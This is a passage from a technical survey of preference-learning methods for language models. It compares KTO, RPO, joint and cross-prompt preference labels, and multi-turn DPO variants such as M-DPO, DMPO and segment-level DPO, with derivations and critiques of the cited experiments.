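Training maximises the average of *v*. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers emphasise desirable or undesirable examples. The reference point *z*₀ is the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training moves the log-ratios of desirable responses above this common level and those of undesirable responses below it.

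KTO never subtracts one response's reward from another's, but the offset still matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that, at the optimum, the reward implied by the log-ratio is the true reward minus β log Z(*x*). In the example, *z*₀ is 0.11 for the best policy, which lies between the log-ratios of the better and worse responses to each instruction, so labels that mark the better one as desirable and the worse one as undesirable fit well. If an annotator instead marks every response with a reward above 2 as desirable, both of A's responses qualify, but no policy can raise both log-ratios above zero at once. KTO therefore works best when annotators mark a response as desirable if it is good for its particular instruction.

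For the main comparison with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so each label showed whether a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 and people judging the open-ended answers. The researchers also report that KTO did not need data from a preference dataset to succeed, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

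Later work makes the comparison less dependent on KTO's exact form. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that KTO has the same optimal policy as DPO when desirable and undesirable examples are balanced and equally weighted. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a close variant that fixes the reference point at zero. Neither method was better on every dataset, but KTO sometimes took 60% longer to train.

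Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), by contrast, does subtract rewards across instructions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, take a batch of training data with *M* winning and *N* losing responses and compare every winner with every loser:

$$L_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\omega_{ij}\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}\right]\right)$$

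The weight ω_ij is larger when a separate model rates the two instructions as similar in meaning. For example, RPO contrasts a good explanation of photosynthesis with a poor answer about the importance of sunlight for plants, but gives little weight to comparisons between answers to unrelated questions. The weights for each winner sum to one.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Z(*x_i*) and Z(*x_j*) differ. They assume that similar instructions have similar offsets, and argue that the weighting therefore makes it reasonable to ignore the difference. This assumption won't always hold. "Plan three days in Lisbon for me" and "Plan three days for me" are very similar, but the assistant can answer the first much better without asking anything.

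A better defence is that RPO's labels come from comparisons within each instruction. Under the best policy in the example, every winner's log-ratio exceeds every loser's by exactly 1, whether both responses answer A or one answers A and the other B. Neither the loss nor the labels include the offset. This defence requires the regret assumption to be roughly true, because RPO assumes that a response that won on its own instruction would also beat one that lost on another.

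Yin and colleagues report that their method did better than DPO and KTO on dialogue and summarisation with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) later applied the method to image generators.

### What joint labels measure

Bansal and colleagues used annotators to test whether a response that wins on one instruction beats a response that loses on another. They took Reddit posts with summaries and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data, picked one response to each instruction at random, and matched it with a response to a different instruction. Annotators decided which response better answered its own instruction, or answered "equal" if neither was better.

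When annotators judge which of two responses better answers its own instruction, their labels measure something closer to how adequate each response is than to its value or regret. A correct answer to "What is the capital of Portugal?" answers its instruction better than a partly complete answer about an unpaid tax bill, but the tax answer may be worth far more to its user. Adequacy is also not quite the same as regret. If a user asks for next week's lottery numbers, the best available reply is that nobody knows them. That reply has no regret, yet an annotator may feel that it doesn't answer the instruction. It is not obvious that labels of adequacy fit the reward scale that JPO's derivation needs.

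The wording of the question was not entirely consistent either. Bansal and colleagues say they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for the response that "better answers its corresponding instruction". But in the prompt in their appendix, they ask only which response is better, and list accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as things to consider.

People found the joint comparisons somewhat harder. Two annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, agreed as follows:

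| Agreement between people | Same instruction | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Single-turn dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives an average of 68% for different instructions, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. The drop is small for dialogues and larger for summaries, where an annotator has to keep two posts and two summaries in mind.

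Most joint comparisons produced a preference. Even when both responses had won on their own instructions, or both had lost, annotators chose between them 71% of the time. In one case where both had lost, one assistant suggested a bath for a scratching dog, and another refused to give a chili recipe because it had no cooking experience. The annotator preferred the dog advice because it at least answered the question. Ordinary labels would not have revealed that preference. These choices are not necessarily reliable, though, because annotators may sometimes have guessed.

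When annotators compared a response that had won its earlier comparison with one that had lost, they preferred the earlier loser 19% of the time and called the two equal 28% of the time. They preferred the earlier winner in only a little over half of all comparisons, or about 73% of those where they had a preference. This is what one would expect if a loss only means that a response was paired with a better one, though Bansal and colleagues found it surprising. In the example, the worse response to A loses its comparison but still has a higher reward than either response to B.

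These results count against RPO's assumption that earlier winners beat earlier losers. However, RPO gives most weight to pairs with similar instructions, and the pairs here were random.

The labels were cheap. About 50,000 comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo cost $100, and 2,000 human comparisons cost $720, or 36 cents each. Both totals include same-instruction comparisons. With one response each, 11,800 instructions can form almost 70 million pairs. However, performance on summaries leveled off after a few thousand comparisons. When JPO used only joint labels, its win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but it changed by less than one point after 4,000.

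### Results of training on joint preferences

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each trained model's answers with the answers in the dataset, on 500 new instructions per task. They averaged the win rates over three training runs and three settings for how randomly the model samples words.

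| Win rate against the dataset's answers | Summaries | Single-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on dialogue. Results varied between runs by almost as much as these gaps, or more. DPO's win rate on summaries, for example, ranged from 64.8% to 69.4%. But JPO was ahead in all three listed runs on both tasks, so the difference is probably not just luck.

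In the main experiment, JPO had about twice as many labels as DPO, because it trained on the same-instruction labels plus a similar number of joint ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on summaries with the same total number of labels for both methods. With its labels split evenly between the two kinds, JPO reached 71.9%, 4.2 points above DPO. With joint labels alone, it reached 71.7%. The extra data seems to explain only about a point of the gain on summaries. Bansal and colleagues did not report the same check for dialogue.

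It is less clear that the gain comes from comparing different instructions. KTO, which needs no joint labels, came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries, so some of JPO's lead over DPO on that task may reflect a weakness of DPO in this set-up. JPO's 3.5-point advantage on dialogue is better evidence that the joint labels help, because KTO did no better than DPO there.

Bansal and colleagues also tested JPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of varied instructions on which an AI judge compares models while correcting for length. JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points, but they collected no joint labels for this test. They paired winning responses to some instructions with losing responses to others and assumed that each winner was better, as RPO does. Their own annotators had agreed with that assumption in only about half of such comparisons.

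The largest weakness is that GPT-3.5-Turbo both provided the training labels and judged the results on summaries and dialogue. If it has a bias toward long or confident answers, JPO may have trained that bias into the model more efficiently than DPO did, which would raise the win rate without people liking the answers more. The 2,000 human labels were used in the analysis of agreement, not in the training or the final scores. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn an AI judge's preferences from joint comparisons, and learn them slightly better than from ordinary ones, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

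### Cross-instruction labels for reward models

Labels that compare responses to different instructions are better suited to training reward models, which avoid the offset problem. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory does not require the two responses to share a prompt. A reward model turns each instruction-response pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts a score from it, so a comparison between any two embeddings can help train the model.

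They also argue that such labels should be more accurate. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal. Suppose they choose the better one with probability σ(*a*Δ), where Δ is the gap between the rewards and *a* measures the annotator's skill. If rewards for responses to one instruction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *a* is also 1, annotators choose correctly 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between instructions with the same standard deviation, the gap between responses to different instructions tends to be larger, and accuracy rises to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across instructions never lowers expected accuracy for a broad class of reward distributions and annotators.

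More accurate labels are not always more useful. In the A and B example, a label that compares two responses to A is right 73% of the time, while a label that compares a response to A with a response to B is right 88 to 98% of the time. But most labels of the second kind mainly confirm that A has higher rewards, which the policy doesn't need.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) make a similar point in *Reviving The Classics*, where they note that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. In their analysis, the information from a comparison depends partly on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.20 for the two responses to A and only 0.05 for the better responses to A and B. But the information also grows with the difference between the two responses' embeddings, and responses to different instructions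 can differ in more ways. If a reward model learns from such a pair how much accuracy or politeness counts, it can apply this to every instruction.

Sun and colleagues tested which effect is larger. They generated responses to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. In the main comparison, they trained each reward model on 40,000 labels, which compared either two responses to the same prompt or two randomly chosen prompt-response pairs. They then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 500 responses to a new prompt. This is a fair test for an assistant because the final choice is always between responses to one instruction.

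Cross-prompt labels gave better reward models overall, and they helped more when the responses to a prompt were closer in quality. Sun and colleagues tested this by ranking ten responses to each prompt. When they compared the two middle responses, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they compared the best with the worst, cross-prompt labels brought little benefit but no clear harm. Two responses picked at random were about as close in quality as the two middle ones, so large gains may be common in practice.

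The labels came from an existing reward model, which the paper calls the "golden" reward model, rather than from people. This model scored every response to every prompt on one scale, and the researchers added errors according to the formula σ(*a*Δ). The same model scored the responses that the new reward models chose. The experiment therefore assumed that a common scale exists and that annotators can use it as easily across prompts as within one. It shows that a reward model can recover such a scale more efficiently from varied comparisons.

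If the golden model learned only from labels comparing responses to the same prompt, its training never determined how scores for different prompts should compare. Differences in score level between prompts would then be by-products of how the network generalises, and the new reward models would have learned to copy them.

The human data from Bansal and colleagues fit the assumption poorly. If labels across instructions were more accurate, annotators should also agree more often, but they agreed less often on both tasks. The two results don't directly contradict each other. Annotators who judge each response against its own instruction may ignore many of the differences between instructions that make the golden model's comparisons easy. But then the predicted gain in accuracy may disappear when people judge responses this way.

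Shen and colleagues extended the idea to choosing which pairs to label. From 500 prompts with ten responses each, they could form 22,500 same-prompt comparisons or about 25 million cross-prompt ones, and they tested eight rules for selecting the most informative pairs. Allowing cross-prompt pairs improved the results per label in most cases. Golden reward models again provided the labels, so the study doesn't show how much longer people would take to make such comparisons or how many more errors they would make.

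### Pairs that people cannot sensibly compare

Some pairs of responses can't be compared well on any scale. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a response to "how to cook fried rice?" and a response to "how to steal my neighbor's wifi?" The first user should get help, but the second is asking for help with something harmful. An annotator who compares a mediocre recipe with a polite refusal has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more, and may favour the recipe just because the request was innocent, in which case the label would reflect the instruction rather than the response.

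A golden reward model still scores both responses in a pair that can't be meaningfully compared, and the higher score determines the preference. Human raters need a way to decline such comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues gave theirs. In the joint-preference study, raters could only choose a response or answer "equal", so two equally good summaries would get the same label as a recipe and a refusal. Removing ties from the AI-generated training labels discards both kinds of pair, but it keeps the pairs on which GPT-3.5-Turbo chose arbitrarily and made the same choice when the order changed.

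Bansal and colleagues suggest comparing only responses to sufficiently similar instructions, an approach similar to RPO's weighting. This would make the annotator's question clearer, but it would probably also reduce the large differences in reward that make cross-prompt labels accurate in Sun and colleagues' theory. Similar wording is also not enough to make two instructions comparable, because a good answer to "How do I get into my own wifi router?" is a bad answer to "How do I get into my neighbor's wifi router?"

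## Extending DPO to whole dialogues

When two dialogues share an opening message, the offset for that message cancels, but each later history has its own offset. Several methods still train on such pairs with a DPO-like loss that sums log-ratios over the assistant's turns. The later offsets cancel within each dialogue if the user's replies are predictable. Otherwise, the loss rewards or penalizes the assistant for chance differences in the user's replies.

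### The log-ratio of a dialogue

Let *s*₁ be the shared opening, *y_h* the assistant's reply at turn *h*, and *u_h* the user's answer to it. The history before the next turn is *s_h* followed by *y_h* and *u_h*. If *U* gives the probability of each possible answer from the user, a dialogue τ with *H* assistant turns has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau\mid s_1) = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(y_h\mid s_h)\;\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}U(u_h\mid s_h,y_h)$$

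Users react to the text, not to the model that wrote it, so *U* is the same whether the policy or the reference model is talking. It therefore cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\Lambda_\pi(\tau) = \log\frac{P_\pi(\tau\mid s_1)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid s_1)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}$$

The log-ratio of a dialogue is the sum of the log-ratios of the assistant's replies.

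The real user's probability of writing each message cancels here. A language model can also assign its own probabilities to the user's words, and those change during training. Standard DPO code would include them in the loss, so developers mask the user's tokens. They leave the words in the history, so that later replies can depend on them, but count their log-ratios as zero.

Without the mask, training would treat the user's answers as something the assistant can choose. That is harmless in JPO, where the instruction comes before the response, but in a dialogue the user's words also come after a reply and affect how good that reply appears. Suppose β is 1 and a reply is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 0 or 2. A loss without the mask would value that reply at log((*e*⁰ + *e*²)/2) = 1.43 instead of its average of 1, even if the reference model predicted users perfectly. The trained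 model would prefer it to a reply that always leads to an outcome worth 1.

### Luck in the user's replies

Masking the user's words does not remove their effect on the preference label. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derived what remains. They give the finished dialogue one reward *r*, charge the usual KL penalty at every turn, and work backwards from the last turn. The value of a reply, *Q*, is the reward itself at the last turn and the average value of the next history at earlier turns:

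$$Q(s_H,y_H)=r(\tau), \qquad Q(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,y_h\big]\ \text{ for } h<H$$

Each history then has a value *V*, and the best policy has the same form as in single-turn DPO:

$$V(s_h)=\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s_h)\,e^{Q(s_h,y)/\beta}, \qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} = Q(s_h,y_h)-V(s_h)$$

*V* is the offset term for that history. Adding the second equation over all turns gives

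$$\beta\,\Lambda_{\pi^*}(\tau) = r(\tau) - V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,y_h\big]-V(s_{h+1})\Big)$$

*V*(*s*₁) is the same for two dialogues with the same opening, so it cancels between them. The offset for each later history appears twice in the same dialogue, once as the average over possible user replies and once for the reply the user actually gave. The two are equal if the assistant could have predicted the reply. Otherwise a difference remains, and it measures luck. Writing ℓ(τ) for the total luck, with good luck positive, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

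$$P(\tau_w\succ\tau_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\Lambda_{\pi^*}(\tau_w)-\beta\Lambda_{\pi^*}(\tau_l)+\ell(\tau_w)-\ell(\tau_l)\big), \qquad \ell(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,y_h\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the assistant answers the sightseeing request in two dialogues with the same question, "Which city will you be in?" One user answers it, which makes the history worth 2. The other leaves, which makes it worth 0. Each reaction has probability 1/2, β is 1, and nothing the assistant says afterwards changes these values. The average is 1, so the first dialogue has luck of +1 and the second −1. The two dialogues have equal log-ratios, so a loss without the luck term gives each a 50% chance of winning. But a label that follows the reward favours the first dialogue with probability σ(2) = 0.88, even though the assistant behaved identically in both.

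The two updates to the question cancel in this pair, so the harm comes from the updates to later replies. If the assistant thanks the first user and says goodbye to the second, training makes the thanks more likely and the goodbye less likely, though there was nothing wrong with either. This is the same problem as comparing responses to different instructions, but it occurs within the dialogue.

More labels don't remove the error from omitting the luck term, even though luck averages zero for any given reply. For example, one reply might reliably lead to an outcome worth 1, while another leads to 12 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. The second is better on average, at 1.2, but wins only 34% of comparisons with the first. If the dialogue ends there, a loss without the luck term will rank the two replies in the wrong order. A separate reward model avoids this because it can score each finished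 dialogue, lucky or not, and reinforcement learning then averages those scores over users.

Xiong and colleagues also show that, with a probability of at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of *V* over the user's replies. If each of nine user replies moves the value of the dialogue by a standard deviation of 0.5, total luck has a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference in luck between two such dialogues then has a standard deviation of 2.1, about as large as the whole difference in the example.

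The luck term disappears if people judge decisions by regret instead of outcomes. The regret of a reply depends on *Q* − *V*, which equals the reply's log-ratio times β, so the dialogue log-ratio fits such labels even when users are unpredictable. The proof by Hejna and colleagues covers environments with random events. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested this in a simulated delivery task where some moves were equally likely to have a good or bad result. Learning from regret-based labels gave near-optimal behaviour in all ten task versions under each of four settings. Learning from noisy labels based on summed reward failed in every version under one of the settings. However, the researchers generated the labels from the same preference model they used for learning, so this test doesn't show which model people follow.

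The regret assumption requires a rater to call the two assistants equally good even if one user answers and the other leaves. Labels based on task success, or on a judge's score for how the dialogue ended, don't meet this requirement.

### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues put the dialogue log-ratio directly into the DPO loss and call the result multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

$$L_{\text{M-DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\Lambda_\pi(\tau_w)-\beta\Lambda_\pi(\tau_l)\big)$$

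(The paper prints the winner and the loser in swapped positions.) *V*(*s*₁) cancels because the two dialogues share an opening, and the later offsets cancel within each dialogue. The luck term is zero only because the loss assumes that the history fully determines each outside message. This assumption is reasonable in the paper's application, where a model solves maths problems by writing code and reading the output, since the same code normally gives the same result. The two dialogues can have different numbers of turns.

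The experiments match that assumption. The final answer determined which run was preferred, so no people or simulated users took part. Multi-turn training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

For conversations with a person or another language model, Xiong and colleagues say that the loss is biased and will not lead to the best policy. They suggest training a second network to estimate *V*, then estimating the luck in each dialogue and adding it to the loss as a margin:

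$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\Lambda_\pi(\tau_w)-\beta\Lambda_\pi(\tau_l)+\hat\ell(\tau_w)-\hat\ell(\tau_l)\big)$$

In the example, the margin would be 2, so the loss would give the correct probability of 0.88 and would not push the model to change its later replies. But this version needs a value network and samples of what else the user might have said, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity. They left it for future work.

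Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, derive the same loss in one step, but their derivation leaves the assumption implicit. They treat a whole run as a single response and scale its reference probability by *e* to the power of the reward over β. This is valid only if the policy can make any run more probable, and a policy doesn't control what a user or an unpredictable tool sends back.

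### DMPO: weighting turns by the histories they lead to

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that the offsets can't cancel over several turns because each depends on its own history. As the derivation by Xiong and colleagues shows, this is too pessimistic when replies are predictable. Their method, DMPO, gets rid of the separate offsets by changing the penalty. Instead of limiting how far the policy's replies depart from the reference model's, it limits the change in how often the policy visits each pair of history and reply. This frequency, discounted over turns by a factor γ below 1, is the occupancy measure:

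$$d^\pi(s,y)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}P(s_h=s,\,y_h=y\mid\pi)$$

The new problem is to maximise the average reward per turn, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy's occupancy and the reference model's. Its solution has one constant *Z* for all histories:

$$r(s,y)=\beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,y)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,y)}+\beta\log Z$$

A dialogue with more turns would still contain more copies of β log *Z*. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each dialogue's discounted sum of rewards by the sum of its discounts, so that every dialogue contains exactly one copy and the constant cancels. The user's probabilities cancel in the ratio of occupancies, as before. To reach a given turn, the model must also have written all its earlier replies, so each reply counts again at every later turn. Collecting the terms gives

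$$L_{\text{DMPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H_w}\varphi(h,H_w)\log\frac{\pi(y^w_h\mid s^w_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_h\mid s^w_h)}-\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H_l}\varphi(h,H_l)\log\frac{\pi(y^l_h\mid s^l_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_h\mid s^l_h)}\right)$$

$$\varphi(h,H)=\frac{\gamma^{h-1}-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

The first reply always has a weight of 1, and the weight decreases with each later reply. As γ approaches zero, only the first reply counts and the loss becomes single-turn DPO.

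DMPO doesn't remove luck. The two assistants who asked the same question still get equal scores. The policy also couldn't achieve the ideal occupancy. That would require multiplying by *e*² ≈ 7.4 the reference model's ratio of histories in which the user accepts to those in which the user leaves, but the user decides whether to accept or leave. Even with a predictable user, each history contains the earlier ones, so a policy can't set their frequencies independently. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their loss a good approximation in changing environments.

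Dividing by length is the other heuristic part. It assumes that people compare something like the average reward per turn instead of the total, and the paper gives no evidence from raters for this. *When and What to Teach* (2026), on training web agents, uses a simpler version that averages the log-probabilities over turns before applying DPO. In a predictable environment, this can bring back an offset that would otherwise cancel. Suppose *V*(*s*₁) is 3, the winner earns a reward of 5 over four turns, and the loser earns 4 in one turn. The summed log-ratios, times β, are 2 for the winner and 1 for the loser, which is the right order, but averaging over turns changes them to 0.5 and 1 and ranks the loser higher.

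There is still a practical case for normalising. In an experiment where the losing runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words, Shi and colleagues found that DPO's results worsened quickly as those runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning runs came from experts and the scores from the environments, so these results are weak evidence about human preferences between conversations. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work at a computer's command line.

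### Segment-level DPO

Whole dialogues also contain many turns that had no effect on the result. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, therefore compare only a segment of each. Their method is segment-level direct preference optimization, whose abbreviation it shares with an unrelated self-distillation method. They trained agents to negotiate, compete and cooperate in simulated social situations. GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and either GPT-4o or a copy of the agent played the other person. To build a pair, they took a dialogue in which the agent scored below 7 out of 10 for reaching its goal, and proceeded as follows:

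1. GPT-4o finds a faulty turn, meaning one that matters for the goal and leaves room for improvement.
2. The agent restarts from the history just before that turn and completes the dialogue five times.
3. The researchers keep the best of the five, judged first by the goal and then by the relationship between the two characters. They drop the case if this dialogue is no better than the original.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the better dialogue that raised the score. The researchers pair it with a segment of the same length from the original.

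With the faulty turn at *e* and *k* assistant turns in each segment, the loss is

$$L_{\text{segment}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{h=e}^{e+k-1}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w_h\mid s^w_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_h\mid s^w_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l_h\mid s^l_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_h\mid s^l_h)}\right]\right)$$

Ma and colleagues start from DMPO's occupancy measure. Both segments have the same length, so they contain the same number of β log *Z* terms, which cancel without any division. The derivation, which they present as rigorous, doesn't quite lead to the loss they use. Each reply counts again at every later turn, so three turns should have weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the loss weights them equally.

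The derivation by Xiong and colleagues gives a better justification for equal weights. If both segments start from the same history, their summed log-ratios differ by the difference in *Q* at their last replies, apart from chance variation in between. The segments don't need to be the same length. The argument also supports ETO, an earlier method that uses the multi-turn DPO loss on whole dialogues. Ma and colleagues criticise ETO for lacking a formal guarantee, but it has one when replies are predictable.

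In practice, training collapsed when the losing segment was longer than the winning one, and results were worse than with equal lengths when it was shorter. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the constant, which no longer cancels when the lengths differ. Another possible cause is that this kind of loss can fall just because the extra losing text becomes less probable, with no matching winning text to balance it.

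They also object that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the sum of rewards. This objection is weaker, because the first discount cancels in the ratio of occupancy measures and the second is an assumption about how much weight the person judging gives to later turns.

Restarting just before the fault removes the effect of luck earlier in the conversation, and cutting off the end keeps irrelevant later replies out of the loss. But the label still comes from the scores of the finished dialogues, so luck within and after the segments still affects it. Choosing the best of five continuations can increase this effect. If each continuation has a 50% chance of going well whatever the agent says, at least one of the five will go well 97% of the time. The researchers would nearly always find a "better" dialogue to learn from, even if the agent's replies were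 no better.

GPT-4o judges which turns to select. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and on average considered its choice of faulty turn correct in 27.3, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a losing segment may also contain good turns or miss some bad ones.

The more recent *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains role-playing characters on pairs of ten-turn segments that continue the same history, and does not search for a fault. At each step, two models from a pool of five each write one continuation with a simulated user, and an AI judge scores both. The loss is the same sum of log-ratios, with the user's tokens masked. The shared history makes the scores easier to compare, but the loss does not correct for a simulated user who happened to react better in one segment.

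### One label for many turns

Even with a perfectly predictable user, one label has to cover many replies, which raises the problem of credit assignment. The gradient of the multi-turn DPO loss is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,(1-p)\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H_w}\nabla\log\pi(y^w_h\mid s^w_h)-\sum_{h=1}^{H_l}\nabla\log\pi(y^l_h\mid s^l_h)\right]$$

where *p* is the probability that the current policy gives to the label. The factor β(1 − *p*) is the same for every turn. If a losing dialogue contains a good question and a bad plan, training pushes down the question as hard as the plan.

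The losses above differ in how they spread the label over the assistant's turns. For a dialogue with four of them, and with DMPO's discount set to 0.9, the weights are:

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over turns | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DMPO | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Segment-level DPO, turns 2 and 3 selected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

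None of these weights comes from the preference label. DMPO sets them by position, so it would give the good question more weight than the bad plan. Segment-level DPO relies on GPT-4o to leave the question out.

Recent work on agents describes the same weakness. Truong and colleagues note that DPO on whole runs, which they call trajectory-level DPO, gives every action the same supervision regardless of what it contributed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that most of a failed run is usually correct. It reports that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure from work on another method, TGPO. *RTPO* (2026) adds that a score for the whole run mixes a turn's own effect with the effects of the state it started from and the chance events after it.

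How much this matters depends on the dialogue. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) analysed reinforcement learning in which every turn receives the same score. They call a turn routine if the choice among the replies the model might give doesn't affect the probability of any final result. Routine turns add noise to the update without changing its average. Compared with a method that knows the value of each turn, the signal-to-noise ratio is worse by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are not routine. If ρ falls from one in four to one in sixteen, the disadvantage doubles. Results from an artificial environment with an adjustable ρ matched this prediction almost perfectly. When most turns matter, a single score can be competitive, because estimating the value of each turn takes extra work and introduces errors.

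Although their result isn't about DPO, the same reasoning applies at the start of DPO training if both dialogues come from the current policy. Routine replies are then equally likely to appear in the winning or the losing dialogue, so their updates average out and add only noise. The reasoning fails when an expert wrote all the winning dialogues, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, because the expert's habits in routine turns differ consistently from the model's. The model will then learn those habits whether or not they matter.

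Comparing single steps from the same state, as *What Broke & Why* recommends, can give more precise credit. The turns that two runs share before they diverge don't show which run is better. *R³L* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, must mask these turns to avoid extra noise, but they cancel in DPO losses that weight every turn equally. After the runs diverge, there may be no identical states. Truong and colleagues instead match similar states in the two runs and apply a DPO comparison to each pair. This gives more comparisons, but each still takes its label from the final result, and the offsets may not cancel when the two histories are only similar.

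Other methods keep the whole run but weight its turns differently. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns where the reference model was less confident, and explicitly neglects randomness in the environment. But low confidence doesn't reliably indicate importance, since a model may be unsure only because there are many equally good ways to say something. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights steps by their effect on privacy. People recorded how they would complete phone tasks as a privacy-minded or a convenience-minded user, and rules scored each action. Weighting the steps by these scores raised the measure of compliance with the user's privacy preferences from 31.9 under DPO to 38.9, and ignoring the padding used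 to align runs of different lengths raised it to 46.2. It is easier to write a rule that scores refusing an app's permission request than one that scores asking a good question.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, combine comparisons of whole runs, single steps and short groups of actions. They argue that whole runs give stable but coarse feedback, while estimates for single steps are noisy when each rests on only a few trials. For each group of actions by an expert, the reference model writes an alternative of the same length from the same history. The researchers then complete the task several times from the end of each group and use the average results to filter the pairs and order them by difficulty. Averaging nine continuations instead of using one cuts the standard deviation due to luck after the group to a third. In a conversation, that would require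 a user willing to continue from the same history nine times.

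## Learning by holding new dialogues during training

A simulated user can continue a conversation from the same point as often as a developer likes, whereas few real users would do this many times. Two algorithms from 2024 have the model hold new dialogues with a simulated user throughout training. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), from Shani and colleagues, compares two dialogues that start from the same opening message. REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, has the model return to a point inside a dialogue and finish it a second time. In both, the model in training writes the assistant's side of every history, which removes history mismatch except where simulated users differ from real ones. Both also average over many finished dialogues, so random variation in the user's replies adds noise but not the bias it causes in multi-turn DPO.

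### A policy that no other policy beats

MTPO doesn't give dialogues a score. Its preference model reads two finished dialogues with the same opening and estimates *P*(τ ≻ τ′), the probability that a rater would prefer τ. Averaging this over the dialogues that two policies would hold gives *P*(π ≻ π′), the rate at which π wins against π′. The target is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

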